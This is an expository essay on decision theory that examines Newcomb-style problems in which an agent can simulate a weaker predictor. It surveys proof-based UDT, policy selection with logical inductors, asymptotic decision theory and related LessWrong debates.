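EDT and FDT both use these numbers. For EDT, two-boxing is evidence that the box is empty, though only weak evidence when s is small. For FDT, the predictor runs the agent's decision procedure with probability s, and in that case the procedure's output determines what is in the box. CDT still recommends two-boxing, at least to an agent that is sure it isn't being simulated.

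At s = 0.002, the predictor is right about every one-boxer but wrong about 99.8% of two-boxers. The threshold of 0.5005 from the standard problem doesn't apply, because it is for a predictor that is equally accurate about both. Under EDT, one-boxing is better whenever the two accuracies add up to more than 1.001, and here they add up to 1.002.

The default forecast doesn't affect the threshold. If the predictor left the box empty whenever it didn't simulate, a one-boxer would expect $1,000,000 × s and a two-boxer $1,000, so s would again have to exceed 0.001 for one-boxing to have the higher expected payoff. But at s = 0.002 the one-boxer would expect only $2,000, much less than if the predictor filled the box by default.

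Flipping a coin to decide whether to simulate reduces only the predictor's average computation. The lower bounds on prediction still apply to each simulation, and the predictor must be able to complete one whenever the coin flip requires it.

The calculation also takes s as fixed. If nearly everyone one-boxes, a predictor that can change s will be tempted to stop simulating, just as Alice is tempted to trust the AI blindly. Suppose the predictor likes giving the million to one-boxers but counts a million given to a two-boxer as a loss of $1,000,000. Then, by the same reasoning as in Alice's game, there is an equilibrium in which it simulates with probability exactly 0.001 and 1% of agents two-box. At that rate, the expected loss from not simulating is $10,000, which equals the price of a simulation.

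### What the agent must not know

The agent can know s and the predictor's code, but it must not find out how the coin landed. If it learns that the predictor didn't simulate it, its choice is no longer evidence about the box's contents and no longer affects them through a copy of its procedure. EDT and FDT then recommend taking both boxes, which pays $1,001,000.

Even a clue such as how quickly the predictor filled the boxes can be enough to make two-boxing better. For one-boxing to be better, the agent's own probability that the predictor ran a simulation, given everything the agent has noticed, has to exceed 0.001. If s is 0.002, a clue that is slightly more than twice as likely without a simulation as with one makes two-boxing better. If s is 0.1, the clue has to be more than 111 times as likely. A predictor that saves nearly all of the cost by rarely simulating therefore has to be very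 good at hiding whether it ran the simulation.

The agent also must not be able to tell when it is in a simulation. Otherwise it could one-box in simulations and two-box in reality, and always get $1,001,000. Kovařík and colleagues make a similar assumption about Bobble's AI, which either doesn't learn that Alice has simulated it or can't react to this. They expect this assumption to become harder to ensure as AI agents become more capable and their situations more complicated.

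How hard it is to build a convincing simulation depends on what the agent can observe. Kovarik and colleagues imagine two donors who each give a trusted third party a program that decides how much they will donate. The programs receive only a list of numbers from earlier simulations, so if the third party's computer is secure, the programs cannot distinguish the real run from a simulated one. If the programs had to send the money from the donors' own online bank accounts, the third party would need to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

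## When the agent can compute the prediction

A predictor can protect itself by hiding the result of a coin toss only if its forecast depends on one. If the predictor's program uses no randomness, an agent that has the code and enough time can run it and learn the forecast before choosing. CONTRARY would use the forecast to prove the predictor wrong. But being able to compute the forecast can also leave an agent with less money, even if money is all it wants.

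Gary Drescher proposed such a case, now called the agent-simulates-predictor problem, in April 2010, and Vladimir Slepnev worked out a formal version in 2011. Drescher partly credited Wei Dai and others, who had already discussed prisoner's dilemmas with the same difficulty.

### How extra computing power loses $999,000

Suppose that the predictor can run for a million steps and the agent for a trillion. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it knows which decision theory the agent follows and how much computing power the agent has, and it reasons correctly from there. The agent follows UDT and can run the predictor's whole program. It reasons as follows:

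1. It runs the program and gets the forecast. The program has only one possible output, so the forecast is now as certain as a result in arithmetic.
2. If the forecast is one-boxing, the opaque box is full. One-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,001,000.
3. If the forecast is two-boxing, the opaque box is empty. One-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,000.
4. Two-boxing is better in both cases, so the agent takes both boxes.

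The argument is a few lines long and applies to any agent of this kind, so the predictor can follow it without running a simulation. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent correctly computes this forecast by simulating the predictor, takes both boxes, and gets $1,000.

If the agent is limited to a thousand steps, it can no longer run the predictor and can only reason that a predictor this good has probably predicted its choice correctly. It one-boxes, as predicted, and gets $1,000,000. The predictor is the same program as before and is right both times. More computing power can't hurt someone betting on dice, because it doesn't affect the roll, but here the predictor takes the agent's computing power into account when filling the box.

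It may seem odd that a UDT agent takes both boxes after computing that the million is there, since it forgoes the extra $1,000 when both boxes are transparent and it can see the million. A commenter called ata asked about this in the discussion under *Another attempt to explain UDT*, which Slepnev posted in 2010 as cousin_it.

UDT scores policies by the probabilities the agent had before its observations, so seeing a full box doesn't affect the scores. But running the predictor's program is a calculation, not an observation, and UDT doesn't require the agent to score its policies before it calculates. If the agent runs the program first, the forecast already has probability 1 when it scores them. Conditioning on a policy can't change a probability of 1, so the box's contents appear to be the same under every policy, and the policy of taking both boxes gets the highest score.

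Slepnev's own answer concerned agents that search for proofs. Such an agent would need a proof that one-boxing leads to a forecast of one-boxing. He said it doesn't find one because it doesn't "know" in advance that its search will use only a small part of its computing power.

### A game in which the weaker player gets $9

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe a bargaining game with the same problem. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. If the sum is more than 10, neither gets anything.

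One player is a human and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate her fully. She doesn't know in detail how UDT works, but she has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, because 0 would earn it nothing and 2 or more would take the sum over 10. So she writes 9, and the agent writes 1.

The agent's best reply to any number n below 10 is 10 − n, so the human gets any amount below $10 that she asks for. She shouldn't ask for 10, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no particular reason to write 0. Her best choice is therefore 9, which leaves the agent with $1. Two equally powerful players would presumably agree on $5 each, so being the better predictor costs the agent $4.

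Soares and Fallenstein call this result uncomfortable and compare the human's position to a "first mover advantage". The players write at the same time, but the agent treats her number as already fixed, just as it would if she had gone first. Something similar happened in the game where the column player chose Right because the row player was known to simulate. But her plan depends on the agent always giving its best reply, so she couldn't safely write 9 against an agent that was sure to write 5 whatever its simulation showed.

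It isn't clear who invented the game. Soares and Fallenstein credit Slepnev's 2011 post, but a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* couldn't find it there and claimed to have thought of it first. Slepnev had already included a version, called "the stupid winner paradox", in a list of open problems in the 2010 discussion.

### Two formal models

In both stories, the weaker side reasons correctly about a program that it can't run. We can make this exact with agents and predictors that search for proofs. Soares and Fallenstein describe a proof-based version of UDT that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that one of its policies leads to that outcome. For Newcomb's problem, with two-boxing as the default, it looks like this:

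```
AGENT():
    for payoff in $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000, $0:
        for act in "one-box", "two-box":
            if there is a proof of
               "if AGENT() = act, then AGENT gets payoff":
                return act
    return "two-box"
```

The agent acts on the first proof it finds, which makes the "if" part of the proved statement true. If its axioms prove only true statements, it must then get the payoff stated in the proof. So it can never find a proof of a higher payoff than the act will earn.

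The predictor searches for proofs that the agent one-boxes or two-boxes. It fills the opaque box if it finds a proof of one-boxing first. Otherwise, including when it finds no proof, it leaves the box empty.

One side uses PA, as FairBot does, and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC proves that PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true. By Löb's theorem, PA can't prove this about itself. To compensate, the side with PA has more computing power. It can search through proofs of every length, using an oracle that detects when an endless search would fail. The side with ZFC can check only proofs of at most N characters.

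The results depend on which side gets which system:

| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent searches | ZFC proofs up to length N | all PA proofs |
| Predictor searches | all PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N |
| Agent's choice | one-boxes | two-boxes |
| Agent's payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Both results use the same lemma. Take a program that always outputs either "one-box" or "two-box", and suppose that ZFC has a short proof that the program stops within a stated number of steps. ("Short" means a length of roughly log N, which grows like the number of digits in N.) Then ZFC also has a short proof of

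the program outputs "one-box" ↔ PA proves that the program outputs "one-box"

The right-to-left direction holds because ZFC proves that PA is sound. For the left-to-right direction, suppose the program outputs "one-box". The record of its run then gives a PA proof of that output, though the proof may be enormous. A machine's memory can take about N characters to describe after N steps, so a record of every step can take something like N² characters. But ZFC only has to prove that such a record exists, which takes far less space than writing it out.

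### Why the agent with less computing power one-boxes

Suppose first that the agent searches for proofs in ZFC and the predictor searches for proofs in PA. The agent's search is limited, so it always stops, and the lemma applies to it. ZFC therefore has a short proof that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does. Since the predictor fills the box when it finds a PA proof that the agent one-boxes, ZFC also proves "if the agent one-boxes, it gets $1,000,000".

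The agent starts at the top of its list, with $1,001,000. If it found a proof that two-boxing pays this much, it would take both boxes. PA would then prove that it takes both, the predictor would leave the opaque box empty, and the agent would get only $1,000. ZFC would have proved something false, which we assume doesn't happen, so there is no such proof. There is no proof that one-boxing pays $1,001,000 either, because the agent would act on it and get at most $1,000,000.

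At $1,000,000, the agent again finds no proof for two-boxing, which never pays that amount. It does find the proof for one-boxing, so it one-boxes. PA can use the record of the agent's run to prove that it one-boxes, and the predictor fills the box.

The agent proves only that the forecast will match its choice. It can't learn the forecast by running the predictor, because the predictor's search has no limit.

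### Why the agent with more computing power two-boxes

Now suppose that the predictor has ZFC and the agent has PA. This time, the predictor's search is limited, so the lemma applies to the predictor. Whatever it forecasts, PA can prove that it makes that forecast, and the agent can find the proof. There are two possibilities:

- If the forecast is one-boxing, PA proves that the opaque box is full and so that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. This is the highest payoff on the agent's list, so the agent takes both boxes.
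- If the forecast is two-boxing, PA proves that the opaque box is empty and so that two-boxing pays $1,000. Neither act pays more, so PA, being sound, proves nothing better. The agent again takes both boxes.

ZFC can carry out this whole argument in a short proof, including the part that relies on PA being sound. The predictor therefore finds a proof that the agent takes both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. It would also leave the box empty if it looked only for proofs of one-boxing, as FairBot looks only for proofs of cooperation, because there is no proof of one-boxing to find.

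In the first model, the agent can't calculate the forecast, so the only useful thing it can prove is that the forecast depends on its choice. In the second, it calculates the forecast directly and treats it as a fixed fact in all its proofs, so it compares the two acts assuming the same contents in the box.

*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, proves the same two results without limits on proof length. It replaces PA with a stronger system, which adds as axioms all true statements of the form "every number n passes this test", where a program can run the test on any given n. "This program never stops" is equivalent to such a statement, so having these axioms is like having a halting oracle. The side with this system also gets a second-level oracle, which can answer questions about programs that consult a halting oracle. The side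 with ZFC gets only an ordinary halting oracle. The agent still one-boxes in the first model and two-boxes in the second, so its loss isn't an artifact of cutting off a search at N characters.

### What the losing agent can't prove

One could defend the agent that two-boxes on the grounds that PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent. An inconsistent ZFC would prove every statement about the agent, true or false. So as far as the agent can prove, the predictor's forecast might be unrelated to its choice, in which case taking the extra $1,000 is reasonable.

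Even so, it is worrying that this agent proves that one-boxing would pay nothing but doesn't prove that one-boxing would pay $1,000,000. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so both statements are true because the agent doesn't one-box. Proving both or neither would at least treat them alike, but the agent proves only the one that leads it to give up the million.

Soares and Fallenstein show that statements of the form "if the program outputs X, the payoff is Y" can be unreliable even when they are provable. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", and that High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't output Med. It also proves "if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3", because a false condition implies anything. A method that judges the program's options by such proofs may therefore pick Med as the best.

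The agent avoids this mistake about itself. If PA proved that the agent two-boxes, it would also prove that one-boxing pays $1,001,000, and the agent would one-box. So if PA is sound, it can't prove that the agent two-boxes, although ZFC can. The agent can work out the forecast but can't prove that the forecast is correct.

Stronger axioms wouldn't be enough to make the agent one-box. Suppose the agent's axioms proved that ZFC is sound, both sets of axioms were in fact sound, and the agent could still search through proofs of every length. If the predictor found a proof of two-boxing, the agent could check that proof and conclude that it doesn't one-box. It could then prove that one-boxing pays $1,001,000, so it would one-box, and the predictor's proof would be wrong. If the predictor found a proof of one-boxing, the agent would calculate that the box was full and take both, so that proof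 would be wrong too. The predictor therefore finds neither proof and leaves the box empty by default. The agent calculates this, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

Soares and Fallenstein also warn that their formal version of UDT can identify the best policy only if a proof exists that the policy leads to a good outcome. They expect no such proof to exist in some cases where other agents search for proofs about what UDT will do.

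### Does the problem contradict itself?

Some readers think the problem makes no sense, because an agent that can compute the forecast could do the opposite, so we can't assume that a weaker predictor gets it right. A related objection is that the problem makes two incompatible assumptions, that the predictor takes the agent's choice into account and that the agent treats the forecast as the same whatever it chooses.

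The first complaint doesn't apply to the formal models. They specify a search and a default, from which it follows that the predictor is right about this particular agent. They don't assume that it is right about every agent, which the diagonal argument rules out. The same predictor can consistently be right about this agent and wrong about CONTRARY.

Drescher dealt with a similar worry about his version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The worry was that no forecast could be right about someone who takes both boxes on seeing the million and only the large box on seeing it empty. In Drescher's version, the predictor has to forecast only what the person would do on seeing the million. It correctly forecasts two-boxing and leaves the large box empty. The person then takes only that box, which doesn't contradict the forecast. A commenter suggested stating the agent-simulates-predictor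 problem in the same way.

The complaint about incompatible assumptions is harder to dismiss because it accurately describes the agent's reasoning. The agent ignores the fact that the predictor's forecast takes the agent's reasoning into account. But this is a criticism of the agent's decision theory, and the problem itself can be consistent.

### Is the predictor just a rock?

Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the 2010 discussion, objected instead that the predictor is, from the agent's point of view, a rock with "two-box" written on it. He argued that taking both boxes is right if the forecast doesn't depend on the agent's decision, and that the agent loses only because whoever set the problem chose an unfavorable rock. He likewise regarded the human who writes 9 as a "$9 rock" and found the result unsurprising.

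Drescher replied that the forecast doesn't depend on the decision in UDT's particular sense of "depend". The problem is supposed to test whether that is the right sense for making decisions, so UDT's own answer can't settle the question. Nesov thought the arguments for UDT's definition might prove strong enough to settle it anyway.

Wei Dai answered Nesov's objection thirteen years later. He wrote that the predictor differs from a rock because it reaches its forecast by reasoning about the agent. It notices that the agent will simulate it, update on the result and then prefer two-boxing whatever the result. The human in the number game reasons the same way before asking for $9. This seems right. If someone replaced the agent's decision procedure with one that visibly always one-boxes, the predictor would fill the box, whereas a rock's prediction would still be "two-box".

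Nesov also questioned the comparison between agents. A simpler agent would have earned $1,000,000, but he considered that a separate decision problem because a different agent faces the predictor. An agent has to decide what to do in its own situation, and learning that other agents do better in theirs doesn't help it decide. Causal decision theorists say much the same about one-boxers who point to their winnings. Slepnev was less willing to set the comparison aside, because a human like him could win in this situation while UDT couldn't, and nobody yet fully understood the implications. By the time Wei Dai replied, Nesov preferred a version in which the agent can simulate the predictor but doesn't have to, and can ignore the result if it does.

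### Is it fair?

No decision theory can do well on every problem, because someone could always set the payoffs to punish agents for using it. For example, a problem could pay agents only for using the rule of choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by calling a problem fair if the payoffs depend on the agent's decisions and not on how it reaches them. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor considers only the agent's choice.

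Chris Leong, who started the discussion on fairness, doubted that the agent-simulates-predictor problem meets this standard, since the predictor can follow some ways of reaching a decision but not others. The doubt seems justified, because two programs that make the same choice can get different payoffs. Suppose one program prints "one-box" immediately and another prints it after a long calculation whose result has no short proof. The weak predictor finds a proof for the first program, which gets $1,000,000, but not for the second, which gets nothing.

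One contributor agreed that the problem isn't fair in spirit. They had defined three basically equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT and couldn't fit this problem into any of them. One class consists of programs that can consult a halting oracle. They hadn't managed to define a fair class for programs without an oracle and considered this an open question.

Another contributor replied that some formal definitions of fairness do count the problem as fair. In a long series of these problems, both sides know what happened in all the earlier ones, and the predictor forecasts by logical induction, which learns from patterns as well as from proofs. If the agent keeps one-boxing, the predictor eventually learns to expect it, however complicated the agent's code is, so only the agent's policy matters in the long run. This is a reasonable defense of the repeated problem, but it is weaker when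 the agent meets the predictor only once, because the predictor then has only the agent's code to base its forecast on.

The contributor who claimed to have invented the number game thought that a problem is fair if it captures something about a real one, and that this game captures something about bargaining. Leong replied that real problems can be unfair too. For example, in some games the other players have a reason to eliminate anyone who is too rational. A different contributor thought some problems were unfair because their predictors, as far as we know, couldn't exist, such as one that never makes a mistake. That objection has little force here, since the predictor is weaker than the agent. The same contributor also pointed out that impossible demands are common in real life.

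Leong and the supposed inventor of the number game disagreed about whether any theory could do well here without doing worse elsewhere. Leong suspected that none could. The other writer proposed combining two theories, one that does well on problems like this and one for the rest. The agent would first identify the kind of problem and then apply the right theory. This works only if the agent can recognize the problem before it computes the forecast, and if the predictor can follow the recognition step as well as the choice. If the agent's code sorts problems in a complicated way, a weak predictor might fail to prove that the agent one-boxes and so leave the box empty.

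In the 2010 discussion, ata had made the simpler suggestion that an agent could choose not to compute the forecast if it can foresee that doing so will lead it to take both boxes. The predictor would foresee that choice too. Slepnev answered that the challenge was to find a general theory that handles this case automatically. He wrote that the formal versions of UDT at the time couldn't do this because they had "no concept of 'stop thinking'".

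## Choosing a policy before computing too much

An agent can get the benefit of stopping early and still use all of its computing power. It thinks briefly, chooses a policy for how to act on each result it might compute later, then finishes computing and follows the policy. If the predictor can simulate the brief first stage, its forecast will match the policy. An agent that has already settled on one-boxing can then compute the forecast without losing anything.

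To choose well in the first stage, the agent needs reasonable probabilities for the results of calculations it hasn't done yet. Ordinary probability theory doesn't supply them, because it gives every provable statement probability 1 from the start. Most of the proposals below use a method called logical induction instead.

### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats probabilities as market prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A reasoner who gives a statement a probability of 50% on day n will buy or sell its shares that day for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a separate program keeps proving theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with a fast strategy and a limited tolerance for losses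 can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices. A strategy is fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

For example, if the price of shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 20 cents as n grew, a trader could keep selling them for an average profit of about 10 cents each. So the price has to approach 10 cents unless there is a fast way to work out the digits. An inductor can learn patterns like this long before the other program proves anything about the individual digits.

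A logical inductor's guarantee covers only the long run, and the probabilities it assigns early on can be absurd. Logical inductors are computable, but the known ones are much too slow for practical use.

### Experiments that nobody can foresee

The obvious way to use an inductor is to run it for as long as possible, estimate the payoff conditional on each act, and choose the act with the highest estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that an agent never observes the results of acts it doesn't take. An agent that wrongly expects $10 to be worse than $5 could take the $5 every time and never learn that it was wrong. The usual remedy is to choose at random on rare occasions.

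These experiments mislead an agent that repeatedly faces a weaker predictor. The predictor can't foresee when the agent will experiment, so it makes the same forecast whether or not an experiment is coming. One-boxing as an experiment therefore always pays $1,000 less than two-boxing would have. The agent learns to take both boxes and ends up with $1,000 each time, as Diffractor (2018) explains in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*.

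*Predictable Exploration* (2017) suggests running experiments that the predictor can foresee, so that the agent learns what happens when others expect it to one-box. But if the agent's own inductor can also foresee the experiments, it assigns almost no probability to the other acts, and its estimates for them are conditional on those improbable events. The approach is also risky in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where an opponent who foresees unconditional cooperation can defect.

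The agent can make exploitation harder by experimenting with policies instead of single acts. One such policy, NicerBot, estimates how likely the opponent is to cooperate and then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. This rewards opponents for cooperating, though a shrewd one might keep defecting until the agent tries something more generous. The agent can keep the estimates meaningful by choosing its policy with an inductor stopped early. The experiments then look random to that inductor but not to a predictor that runs longer.

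### Policy selection

Abram Demski turned this into an algorithm in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent faces a numbered series of problems and can run its inductor for n days on problem n, where a "day" is one round of trading. It also has a function f that grows much more slowly than n, such as the logarithm.

```
AGENT(n):
    early = INDUCTOR run for f(n) days
    policy = the one with the highest expected payoff under early
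    (in rare experiments: a policy picked at random)
    late = INDUCTOR run for n days
    return policy(late)
```

With n equal to a million and logarithms to base 2, the agent chooses its policy after about 20 days of trading and uses the other 999,980 days to compute the information the policy needs. A policy can be any program on a slowly growing list, so it can use the later beliefs in complicated ways or ignore them.

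The early inductor may not assign a probability to statements about problem n, because writing them down takes too long. Demski therefore has it estimate the average payoff of a policy over all the problems with the same value of f. The list of policies has to grow slowly enough for these estimates to remain accurate. The experiments depend on mathematical statements chosen so that the early inductor can't predict them.

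Suppose the predictor runs its own inductor for 1,000 days and fills the opaque box if it expects one-boxing. The predictor can work out which policy the agent chose on day 20, including whether the agent was experimenting. On day 20 the agent doesn't know the forecast, but it has learned from earlier problems that one-boxing policies go with full boxes. It therefore expects about $1,000,000 from "one-box whatever the later beliefs say" and about $1,000 from "always take both". It chooses the first policy, and the predictor fills the box. By day 1,000,000 the agent has computed that the opaque box contains the $1,000,000, but it still follows its policy and takes only that box.

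A predictor that fills the box whenever one-boxing is likely enough still lets the agent take both boxes occasionally. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to the probability that the agent one-boxes, the best policy is to one-box every time.

A comment under *Predictable Exploration* explains why this doesn't seem to work with proof searches. The agent would have to stop early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent does, but late enough to have established that the predictor's proofs are reliable. Because of the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, there is probably no proof length that meets both conditions. An inductor can learn from a stronger proof system's track record that the system is reliable, so it is likely to have a suitable stopping point.

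### Where policy selection succeeds and fails

Policy selection also handles counterfactual mugging. Suppose someone picks a distant digit of π that neither they nor the agent has computed. If the digit is even, they ask the agent for $100. If it is odd, they pay the agent $1,000, but only if they predict that it would have paid the $100. Before anyone knows the digit, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450. An agent that computes the digit first and finds that it is even sees no reason to pay. An agent that uses policy selection pays as long as the digit is too hard to compute in f(n) days.

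An agent that chooses its policy early also resists XOR blackmail. A good predictor sends the agent a letter asking for money if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster has struck, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. Paying is therefore evidence that there was no disaster, but it doesn't prevent one. When the early inductor compares whole policies, it finds that disasters are equally common whether the agent's policy is to pay or refuse, and that refusing saves money.

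Demski thinks policy selection fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent gets 5 points for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge, but a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses as an experiment, leaving it with 0. The agent should cross whenever it isn't experimenting. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose the early inductor has seen a proof of C. Crossing then looks worthless, so the best policy is to stay.
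2. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be experimenting, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
3. Therefore, if C is provable, C is true. By Löb's theorem, C is provable.

Once the early inductor finds this proof, the agent crosses only in experiments, and each explosion seems to confirm its belief. Making f grow more slowly only delays this.

Demski hadn't checked the argument in detail. In the comments, Paul Christiano said he didn't believe it without more careful thought, and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth wanted to cross. Demski replied that such a trader would go broke immediately if prices jump to 100% as soon as a theorem is proved, but agreed that the argument needed checking.

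### When to stop

In policy selection, the agent must choose at a time f(n) that is late enough for the inductor to have learned something but before the predictor finishes. If the predictor runs for only 15 days instead of 1,000, an agent choosing on day 20 already knows the forecast, so it treats the contents of the box as fixed and takes both boxes. Using the logarithm of the logarithm would move the choice to about day 4, but by then the inductor would have learned almost nothing.

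Demski called policy selection a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing f. A slower-growing f protects the agent from more kinds of harmful knowledge, but the agent then takes longer to behave sensibly. In one of his examples, a creator builds a robot to plant flowers and switches it on only if it will predictably plant them. The robot would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It has to choose its policy before it can infer that it exists, and a single axiom about itself, or one look around, could be enough for it to infer this too early.

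Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could avoid the problem by checking for such cases at the very beginning and deciding what to do as soon as it found one. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor to recognise them. Richard Ngo suggested using an even earlier inductor to decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that extra stages give more protection against harmful knowledge but leave the first decision to an even less informed inductor. He argued that no general solution exists, because an agent would have to know which facts it wanted to ignore before it had thought about them.

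*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a different approach, in which the agent was in effect uncertain about which mathematical theory was true, when it needed to be uncertain about what particular programs would output.

### Asymptotic decision theory

Another proposal, asymptotic decision theory, has no early stopping time. The agent gets a finite list of embedders, which are possible descriptions of its situation. An embedder is a function that takes any agent's strategy and returns the payoff that strategy would earn. For Newcomb's problem, one embedder might use the strategy for both the agent's choice and the forecast, while another might use it only for the choice and keep the forecast fixed.

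In Diffractor's account, the agent first puts itself into each embedder and compares the expected payoff with the one it expects in reality. It discards any embedder where the two differ by more than a tolerance that shrinks over time. From the rest, it picks the embedder that offers the highest payoff and copies the strategy that does best there.

The true embedder assigns $1,000,000 to the strategy "always one-box" and $1,000 to "always take both", so an agent that uses it copies the first strategy and one-boxes. The agent doesn't need random experiments to learn what one-boxing pays, and it doesn't calculate what it would gain by taking both boxes against a forecast it has already computed.

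The optimism in this method causes trouble if the list of embedders is infinite. Diffractor's example is a button that gives the agent an electric shock. For every number n, some embedder predicts that the button will be pleasant after n shocks. However many shocks the agent gets, at least one of these embedders still fits the evidence and predicts a high payoff, so the agent keeps pressing. A commenter suggested penalizing complicated embedders. The theory also considers each choice separately, and an agent that follows it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

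The most disputed objection comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, and the worst outcome is a crash. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* (2017) argues that two of these agents would crash. Each could adopt an embedder in which the other driver believes it faces whatever strategy the agent inserts. "Always go straight" scores well in that embedder because the other driver would learn to swerve. The paper attributes the crash to the test used to discard embedders, which is applied to the agent itself instead of the policy it chooses, and raises the worry that fixing the test would also stop the agent from one-boxing.

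Diffractor replied that the agents wouldn't keep crashing. After enough crashes, an embedder that kept predicting a swerve would fail the check, and the remaining embedders would lead the agents to swerve. A commenter then described an embedder that could still pass the check by treating two agents differently even if they always acted alike, but conceded that the original theory doesn't allow such embedders.

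However, Diffractor also found a mistake in the original proof that the theory does at least as well as any strategy on its list. Suppose an agent chooses between two moves and earns 1 point for matching an opponent who uses the same probabilities. Always choosing the first move earns 1 point, and so does always choosing the second. The original theory mixes equally good strategies evenly, so the players match half the time and the agent averages half a point. Diffractor offered a new conjecture with stricter conditions, but four weeks later *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) reported that the game of chicken was a counterexample to it as stated.

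### Learning that the policy matters

Decision theorists usually take a model of the world as given and ask how an agent should choose. In the discussion under *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019), Vanessa Kosoy argued that this is the wrong place to start, because how an agent chooses can't be separated from how it learns its model. A real agent has to learn somehow that the predictor is accurate. If it plays Newcomb's problem many times, it finds that one-boxing is followed by $1,000,000, and it comes to believe that taking one box causes the money to be there. Kosoy claimed that any program that learns from rewards would therefore end up one-boxing, even one that looks like CDT.

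Kosoy's claim doesn't hold for every learner. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) proved that a program that learns a value for each act can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, meaning one that chooses only acts that are optimal given that the agent has that policy. Suppose the predictor can foresee the agent's usual behaviour but not its experiments. If the agent usually one-boxes, the box is full, and an experiment with two-boxing earns $1,001,000. One-boxing isn't ratifiable here, so the program can't settle on it. Kosoy's claim does hold if the predictor foresees every choice, including experiments.

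A learner also has trouble modelling a world that contains a predictor of itself. Kosoy told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent cannot include itself among its own hypotheses, because running the agent takes more computing than running any of them. She compared the difficulty to paradoxes of self-reference. Her solution uses incomplete models, which predict some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent judges each model by the payoff it can guarantee if that model is true.

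She used repeated XOR blackmail, with termites as the disaster, to show how this works. Suppose termites strike 1% of the time and cost $1,000,000. One incomplete model specifies only that termites strike 1% of the time whatever the agent does. Under this model, refusing to pay guarantees an average loss of at most $10,000 per round. In another model, paying after a letter prevents termites. This matches everything the agent observes, but the model doesn't specify how often letters arrive, so the agent can't use it to rule out a loss of $1,000,000 in every round. The agent therefore follows the first model and refuses.

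Demski agreed that learning and choosing belong together, and asked about a predictor much weaker than the agent. Kosoy answered that the agent can model a predictor that learns from its past choices, and so will learn to one-box, but will learn to take both boxes if the predictor only analyses its code and ignores its choices. She doubted that the second case was a fair test, and recalled joking about a "predictor" that consists of the single instruction "return DEFECT", with a comment that it defects only because it knows the agent will. Demski accepted that an agent shouldn't care about a predictor that weak.

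Kosoy and Demski disagreed more about agents that care little about the future. If the predictor forecasts whatever the agent did last time, one-boxing costs $1,000 now but puts $1,000,000 in the box at the next meeting. It therefore pays if the agent values a dollar at the next meeting at more than a tenth of a cent today. Kosoy said that an agent who values it less should take both boxes, since it prefers the money now. Demski replied that impatience can't be the whole explanation, because a predictable one-boxer would do better even in the first meeting if both sides could think for a while beforehand and the predictor could read the agent's code. He added that if both sides knew which meeting was the last, one-boxing could unravel, as cooperation does with a fixed depth limit.

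Kosoy raised the usual objection that a much stronger agent could prove the predictor wrong. Demski answered that the agent has no reason to do so and could instead practise on small problems of the same kind and learn that it is better to make some decisions early, while the predictor can still follow them.

By the end, Kosoy had expressed this in her own terms. The predictor simulates the agent in each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and defects if the simulation takes too long. The agent can then learn an incomplete model in which the predictor cooperates if the agent cooperates and doesn't run programs that need a lot of computation. If the predictor can't be exploited, no other model guarantees a higher payoff, so the agent learns to cooperate. This agent has something like the missing concept of "stop thinking", and it learns from experience when to stop. But it needs many rounds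 to learn this, and the original problem has only one.

### The cost of ignoring what one computes

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto argues that choosing a policy early has a drawback that no clever design can remove. Letting its actions depend on later discoveries helps an agent respond to its actual situation, but it can also let others exploit the agent. The agent has to weigh this benefit against this risk using the beliefs it holds when it chooses the policy, and those beliefs may be badly wrong.

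Suppose an agent commits on day 20 to one-boxing no matter what it computes later. On day 500 it discovers that the predictor's program has a bug and forecasts two-boxing for everyone. The opaque box must be empty, but the agent still takes only that box and gets nothing. It would have done better with the policy "one-box unless the predictor turns out to be broken", but it would have had to think of that possibility by day 20.

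Soto worries more about what happens when several such agents meet. In the game of chicken, a driver who initially expects others to give way will think it best to commit to going straight before learning anything about them. If both drivers start with this belief, both will commit and they will crash.

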